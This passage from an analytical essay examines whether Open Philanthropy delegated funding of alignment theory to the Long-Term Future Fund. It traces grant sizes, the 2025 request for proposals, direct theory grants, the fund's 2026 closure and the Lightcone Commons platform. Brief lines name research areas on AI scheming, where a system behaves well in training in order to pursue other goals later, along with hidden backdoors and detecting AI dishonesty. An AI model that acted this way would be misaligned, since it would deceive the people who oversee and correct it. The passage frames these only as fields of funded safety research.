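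Some information did pass between the LTFF and Open Philanthropy. Bergal wrote that reading the LTFF's applications had given her a better sense of what Open Philanthropy might fund, and that her LTFF work had led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to look into certain areas sooner, though she did not name them. Zabel wrote that the funds had supported projects that Open Philanthropy "often thought seemed valuable" but had not encountered itself, so somebody at Open Philanthropy had almost certainly looked at past grants.

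This evidence meets the third test. Open Philanthropy had good reason to expect the LTFF to fund some theory, though there is no sign that it had a particular amount in mind.

### Did Open Philanthropy want theory?

The best evidence that Open Philanthropy was delegating comes from Zabel's part of the announcement. She said it wanted to encourage other grantmakers in its own fields, to guard against "our own potential blindspots", but balanced this against wanting to save its support for the projects that seemed best to it.

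Open Philanthropy plausibly had trouble judging alignment theory. In 2016, it doubted MIRI's theoretical programme but did not fully trust its own verdict. A funder in that position might reasonably pay someone else for a second opinion. The LTFF would have been an obvious choice, because it already backed theorists and Open Philanthropy employed its chair.

Still, guarding against blind spots in general is very different from wanting to fund theory. A funder takes that precaution because it doesn't know what it is missing, but Open Philanthropy had already reviewed and funded theory. Its doubts about theory may have been mistaken, but they came from that review.

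Zabel's remark about good applications that went to the LTFF and never reached Open Philanthropy is no more specific. Some of these may have come from theorists, but the remark applies equally well to a student with a good idea for an experiment or to someone working on pandemics.

Her account of the match suggests that Open Philanthropy was not trying to fund a particular subject. She said the aim was to amplify the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the funds and thought them worth supporting, and she cautioned that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement. She did say that, based on past experience, the funds' processes were reasonable. A donor that wanted more theory would have had little reason to let the public decide how much money the LTFF received. This argument applies only to the match, because Open Philanthropy had set the size of its earlier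 awards itself.

In the announcement, Parikh hoped that more independence would allow EA Funds to pursue activities that Open Philanthropy considered less promising than the funds' current work. This referred to activities that EA Funds had yet to try. The LTFF was already funding theorists, so the remark did not give it permission to fund theory.

Zabel and Bergal both worked on Open Philanthropy's community growth team, which made the awards. Two of Bergal's own LTFF grants fit that team's aims better than a plan to support theory. She was the first to evaluate the large 2022 grant to SERI MATS, and she also evaluated the grant to ARC for a retreat for contest winners. She argued that the winners were unusually likely to contribute to alignment and that such retreats had a good record of getting people more involved. In the write-up of the MATS grant, Parikh praised the programme for creating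 mentorships when junior researchers had few other openings. Both arguments support bringing people into the field, whether or not they do theory.

Aghion and Tirole's formula gives another reason not to infer Open Philanthropy's purpose from the lack of restrictions. Suppose Open Philanthropy put no value on theory, which received about 8% of the LTFF's money, and valued the rest of the fund's work as before. In the earlier example, *α* would fall from 0.7 to about 0.64, and Open Philanthropy's expected return would fall from 0.44*B* to about 0.41*B*, which is still eight times what it could expect by itself. A funder indifferent to theory would therefore have had almost as much reason to leave the LTFF unrestricted as one that valued it.

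A funder that thought theory was harmful would have had a reason to insist on restrictions. The lack of restrictions is therefore much better evidence against abstention than for delegation.

If Open Philanthropy wanted theory, the LTFF was also an awkward way to get it, because the fund had no commitment to theory and its managers disagreed about alignment agendas. Parikh expected EA Funds to decide some cases differently from Open Philanthropy, but did not plan to steer against its perspective deliberately. Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI another grant, or asked the LTFF to spend a minimum amount on theory. Its published awards contain no such request, and there is no public sign that it objected when the fund's grants for agent foundations and similar work fell sharply after April 2023. The lack of a public record is only moderate evidence against delegation, since private conversations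 may have covered all of this.

### The size of the grants

Open Philanthropy may have left theorists to the LTFF because the grants they wanted were small. Assessing a $25,000 stipend can take as long as assessing a grant ten times as large, and Open Philanthropy had too few people to do it. In September 2023 only one of its staff worked full time on technical safety grants. A participant in Zhang's discussion guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams made roughly as many grants as the LTFF did, at 10 to 20 times the size.

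Bergal, who knew both funders from the inside, said the LTFF had been one of the first to make small grants to individuals and had become a big funder of individuals, smaller projects and new organisations. Kosoy is the only theorist among the seven grantees she singled out. The others include a podcast, a prediction market company and a forecasting tournament.

*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* adds that other funders might accept applications only at certain times, expect a long track record or avoid controversial work. These obstacles would keep out many independent theorists, but would just as easily keep out newcomers proposing experiments.

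The two funders did have one informal division of labour. According to an LTFF manager, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund an organisation both directly and through the LTFF. The LTFF therefore did less evaluation of organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, but it did not reduce its evaluation of individuals. A theorist employed by ARC would thus tend to depend on Open Philanthropy, and one working alone on the LTFF, without anyone having considered the value of theory.

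The known grants fit a split by size and type of recipient better than a split by subject.

| Type of grant | Theory | Empirical work |
|---|---|---|
| Large grants to organisations | Open Philanthropy funded MIRI and ARC | Open Philanthropy funded Redwood and CAIS |
| Stipends and small projects | The LTFF funded Wentworth and Kosoy | The LTFF funded Joseph Bloom and John Burden |

Open Philanthropy did not sort grants strictly by subject. If it had, it would have left MIRI and ARC to other funders and funded Bloom and Burden itself. Instead, the LTFF gave Bloom $50,000 to study the inner workings of models that learn to choose actions, and Burden about $210,000 for two years of work on risks from large models. It also gave $167,480 to a team of four who wanted to detect dishonesty in AI systems from their internal workings.

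From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF's theory grants averaged about $39,000, and its other published grants averaged about $38,000. So smaller requests don't explain why theorists ended up at the LTFF. They asked for about as much as its other grantees, most of whom had nothing to do with theory.

Size does not explain everything, however. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals restricted applications by subject, so a $100,000 programme of pure mathematics was ineligible even though a neural network experiment of the same size was eligible.

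Bergal posted that call while she was chairing the LTFF. She may have felt free to keep it narrow because theorists could apply to the LTFF instead. That would come close to delegation, but she and her co-author, Nick Beckstead, did not give this as a reason for the narrow call.

Comparing how Open Philanthropy treated theorists and empirical researchers who wanted similar sums would separate the two explanations. If it left both groups to the LTFF equally often, grant size and staff time are enough to explain the split. If it funded the empirical researchers itself and turned away equally promising theorists, the subject mattered. Even then, delegation would require some sign that Open Philanthropy was counting on the LTFF to support the theorists, such as a habit of referring them there.

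MATS participants are a natural comparison group because they finished at the same time, often wanted similar stipends and included both theorists and experimenters. Bergal said in September 2023 that Open Philanthropy was still funding some individuals it had found without an open call, and that it might fund some MATS participants. A list of the participants it considered, with their research topics and the outcomes, would be better evidence than any of the public statements, but Open Philanthropy has not published one.

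Open Philanthropy's application records might not be enough to tell whether this was delegation. Bergal estimated that about one in ten of the LTFF's strong applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. If theorists did so at the same rate, Open Philanthropy had the chance to accept or reject the recipients of only about three of the LTFF's 33 theory grants from January 2022 to March 2024.

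## What happened after the match ended

Open Philanthropy has listed no further regranting money for the LTFF since the match. It has funded more theory directly, mostly about neural networks. It set a high bar for funding work on agency, which made up much of the LTFF's narrow theory total.

If Open Philanthropy was relying on the LTFF to fund theory, we would expect it to have renewed the money, found another intermediary or funded theorists directly. If it was choosing not to fund theory, it should have done none of these. If it funded theory only incidentally, its later grants should show no particular pattern.

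These predictions are loose because so much else changed. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, and more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy had one person working full time on technical grants in September 2023, while the MATS page lists two program officers, a chief of staff and an operations associate.

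A funder that triples its spending will probably pay for some theory even if it has no view on theory. Suppose the chance of seeing direct theory grants by 2025 was 80% if Open Philanthropy had been delegating and 60% if the theory was incidental. Seeing those grants would multiply the odds of delegation by 80/60, or about 1.33, which would raise a 20% estimate of delegation to only 25%. These percentages are invented, but any pair with a similar ratio would have a similarly small effect.

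A failure to renew is just as hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy and EA Funds had said they wanted more distance from each other, which is a reason to stop paying regardless of what the LTFF funded. Good Ventures also narrowed the range of causes it would support. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz distinguished Open Philanthropy from its staff, many of whom he said disagreed with him. So a grant could lapse because the donor had lost interest, even if the staff had not.

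Theorists, including some of the LTFF's own grantees, had also found other backers. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a project list from the British government research agency ARIA, includes Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory agenda, Alfred Harwood's Dovetail Research and a project by Daniel Murfet of Timaeus. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners put together £27 million for alignment research in general, and chose their first 60 grantees from over 800 applications. A donor that wanted theory funded might reasonably have left some of it to these funders.

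### Renewal and other intermediaries

EA Funds had thought a second match was possible, but the published lists show only the operating grant of January 2025.

Open Philanthropy did support individual researchers through another organisation. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) reports $2,321,550 in March 2025 for participants in the winter 2024–25 MATS programme to extend their projects. MATS then stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but few of the participants the LTFF had funded worked on theory. If the 2025 participants were similar, Open Philanthropy had found another way to fund small projects, but very few of them were theory.

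### Theory in the 2025 call for proposals

Unlike the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) included areas for theorists. It offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and put a dagger beside those where it would hold proposals to a high standard.

| Area | Mark | What a theorist could propose |
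|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Ways to calculate the chance of an output too rare to find by sampling |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Why training leads networks to some solutions and not others |
| Conceptual clarity about risks | Dagger | Arguments about threats and research agendas, and work on the nature of agency |
| New moonshots for superintelligence | Dagger | A wholly new technical approach to alignment |

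The starred area concerns failures that are too rare to find reliably by random testing. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A developer who tests it on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but users who send it several billion requests will probably trigger it. Researchers try to estimate the probability of such failures from the model's internal activity. They can check a method on failures common enough to count, then apply it to rarer ones. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, recommends the area to people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

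Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a training process to pick one solution when many fit the data. Open Philanthropy wanted to know, among other things, how likely training is to produce scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so it can pursue a different goal later. It preferred experiments for any question they could answer, but argued that some questions involve searching through more possible inputs than anyone could test. It also thought theory might become more necessary as AI systems improve, partly because people may have reason to distrust what the systems tell them.

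Open Philanthropy required theorists to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic settings and to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. It also preferred regular tests, first on toy models and then on language models. A project that did all of this would often have met only the broad definition used in the count of LTFF grants.

Open Philanthropy was less receptive to agent foundations. It said it "may" support foundational research into agency and intelligence, but it marked this topic with a dagger and encouraged applicants who had another option to take it. It explained that the topic had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that Open Philanthropy might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It had expressed much the same doubts about MIRI's work in 2016.

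The second reason is one that leads funders to delegate, but Open Philanthropy's lists show no regranting money for the LTFF that year. This is evidence against delegation for agent foundations in particular, but it doesn't apply to 2022, when Open Philanthropy was paying the LTFF and had far fewer staff. Open Philanthropy wasn't hostile to the LTFF's theorists in the call either. The guide cites Kosoy's explanation of her agenda and John Wentworth's criticism of other people's agendas as examples of the conceptual writing Open Philanthropy had in mind.

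The size of the grants still mattered. Open Philanthropy expected grants to typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, though it said it was open to many sizes. Of the 33 theory grants that the LTFF made from January 2022 to March 2024, 23 were under $50,000. Someone who wanted $11,000 to study decision theory would have been an unusual applicant to Open Philanthropy because of both the amount and the topic.

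### Direct grants for theory

The clearest theory grant since 2024 went to the University of Texas at Austin. Good Ventures lists $1,650,000 over three years for research led by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem. That is more than the $1.38 million the LTFF spent on all its middle-definition theory in 27 months, although the yearly amounts are similar.

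In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said he would use the money to build up a group of students and postdocs to work on understanding neural networks, backdoors hidden by cryptography, and how models behave when conditions differ from their training. He also hoped the group would act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with problems in theoretical computer science. Some of his students were already working closely with ARC, the main recipient of Open Philanthropy's theory money in 2022.

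One of Aaronson's readers asked whether alignment theory could make progress while deep learning had so little theory behind it. Aaronson replied that theory could contribute in several areas but would play a smaller part than experiment. He also repeated an argument that Ilya Sutskever and others had made to him when he joined OpenAI in 2022, that proof matters more in safety than elsewhere in AI because it isn't enough that a method worked when someone tried it.

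Open Philanthropy also gave Timaeus, a singular learning theory group, two grants totalling $1,557,000 for operating expenses. The LTFF had given the group $100,000 in April 2024. This would fit a division of labour in which a small fund finds groups early and a large one supports them later. Timaeus counts as theory only under the broad definition, as it did in the LTFF count.

Good Ventures describes a third award too vaguely to classify. It lists $885,000 for AI safety research and field-building at the same university under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. Tarsney is a philosopher, so some of the work may be conceptual, but Good Ventures doesn't say so.

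The 2025 call probably did not produce either of the two clearer cases. Good Ventures does not connect Aaronson's grant to the call. The Timaeus award appears in Open Philanthropy's AI grants list among awards from about the beginning of 2025, which is probably too early for applicants to have gone through the process. It is therefore unclear how much of the $40 million went to theory, and a list of the winners by research area would add the most to this evidence.

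The grants to Aaronson and Timaeus total $3,207,000. If both belong to 2025, they made up about 2% of the technical team's grants that year, compared with 2.4% of a smaller total for ARC's two grants in 2022. Theory grants from the call would raise the 2025 share, but these two alone suggest that Open Philanthropy's theory funding grew because its overall funding grew. This is much easier to explain if theory had no special place in its plans than if it had a settled policy of keeping its money away from theory.

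### The LTFF's last two years

The count of the LTFF's theory grants stops in March 2024, so it doesn't show whether the grants became fewer or smaller after that. Applying the same three definitions to the later entries in EA Funds' grants database would extend the count.

The fund's lifetime total does suggest that it was spending less. If that total includes private grants, the 27 months already counted account for about half of it, which leaves a little under $17.5 million for the rest of the fund's life, roughly seven years. If the fund had kept spending $490,000 a month, as it did in 2023–24, until July 2026, that would have used $13.7 million of the remainder and left less than $4 million for 2017 to 2021, which seems low for five years. Monthly spending therefore probably fell again, and so did spending on theory, unless theory's share rose.

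The fund closed on 11 August 2026, the date on both announcements listed in EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). This was a change of plan, as EA Funds had earlier said it was hiring full-time leaders for the LTFF, who would probably rename it.

Caleb Parikh gave the managers' reasons in the closing announcement from EA Funds, but noted that his colleagues might not agree with all of them. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, and he thought full-time grantmakers rarely developed such deep views of a field. The managers now had other work that they thought more valuable. Other funders had set up large programmes for technical safety and career changes. Such programmes hardly existed when the LTFF began in 2017.

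He also described friction with CEA, the charity that housed the fund. Many of the grants that excited him most were legally complicated or risky for CEA's reputation, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit CEA. Grants to individuals were one of his examples. The LTFF funded most of its theorists as individuals, so this friction may have made theory a little harder to fund, though he didn't mention theory.

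He also did not mention Open Philanthropy's withdrawal or a shortage of money. The LTFF continued for two and a half years after the match ended and closed with about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserves in July 2023. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads at EA Funds.

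The new fund has full-time staff and takes applications at any time, with grants typically below $150,000. It focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. A theorist could apply under technical AI safety, but EA Funds does not single out theory. Parikh advises the fund, but donors can't assume that it will judge theorists as his former colleagues did. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can applies the same caution to the fund as a whole. It had evaluated the LTFF but decided that it could not rely on that evaluation for a new team with a different scope.

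### Lightcone Commons

Most of the $2.8 million is going through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026 by Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers. In his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, he put the LTFF's contribution to the first round at about $2 million, which would leave about $0.8 million for the fund's usual process. He expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million in total.

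Evaluators on the platform list the projects they would support, in order, and say how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can do the same, or rank the evaluators. A funder might follow one evaluator until her remaining recommendations look no better than a second evaluator's, and then support both. If a funder puts $500,000 behind an evaluator who spends a fifth of it on theory, and $500,000 behind one who spends none, theorists get $100,000. The funder could raise that to $180,000 by moving another $400,000 to the first evaluator, whereas the LTFF's donors had no such control.

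Funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $4 million and is willing to see a theorist receive up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $80,000 and $20,000, and the second funder pays the other $50,000. Without the first funder, the second would have paid the full $150,000, as long as its budget allowed. In that case, the first funder's $80,000 made no difference to the theorist and instead freed $80,000 for the second funder's other projects. So the platform can show exactly who paid for theory, but not whose money caused the theorist to be funded.

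This is more explicit delegation than Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF, because a funder who ranks evaluators openly hands them the choice of projects. Before funders lock in the final allocation, they can read nearly all the evaluations, simulate where their money would go, and withdraw. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had to guess the LTFF's future theory grants from its past ones.

Delegating would also save funders time. Habryka suggests about 50 hours for a funder who chooses projects directly, 10 hours for one who decides which evaluators to trust, and as little as two or three for one who brings a trusted evaluator along. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, recalled that evaluators in a round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses the same basic method, had faced more than 200 applications in a nominal 30 hours, or about nine minutes each. Evaluators on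 the new platform can ignore subjects they don't know, and he planned to do so. Funding for theory would then depend on whether any evaluator chose to cover it.

Taking part still doesn't prove that a funder wants theory. A funder might follow an evaluator for her views on AI policy and end up paying for two mathematicians she also backs, which would again be incidental funding. A funder who moved money towards an evaluator because she backed theorists would be delegating theory in the full sense, and this could show up in the rankings.

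Moskovitz is one of the largest funders in the first round. Habryka mentions Coefficient Giving only as the organisation that helped Moskovitz make more than a billion dollars in earlier grants, and EA Funds lists Moskovitz, not Coefficient Giving, among the participants. The announcements don't show which evaluators, if any, Moskovitz will follow. His choices would be evidence of what he wants in 2026, but only weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff wanted from the LTFF in 2022. The first recommendations are due by 22 October 2026.
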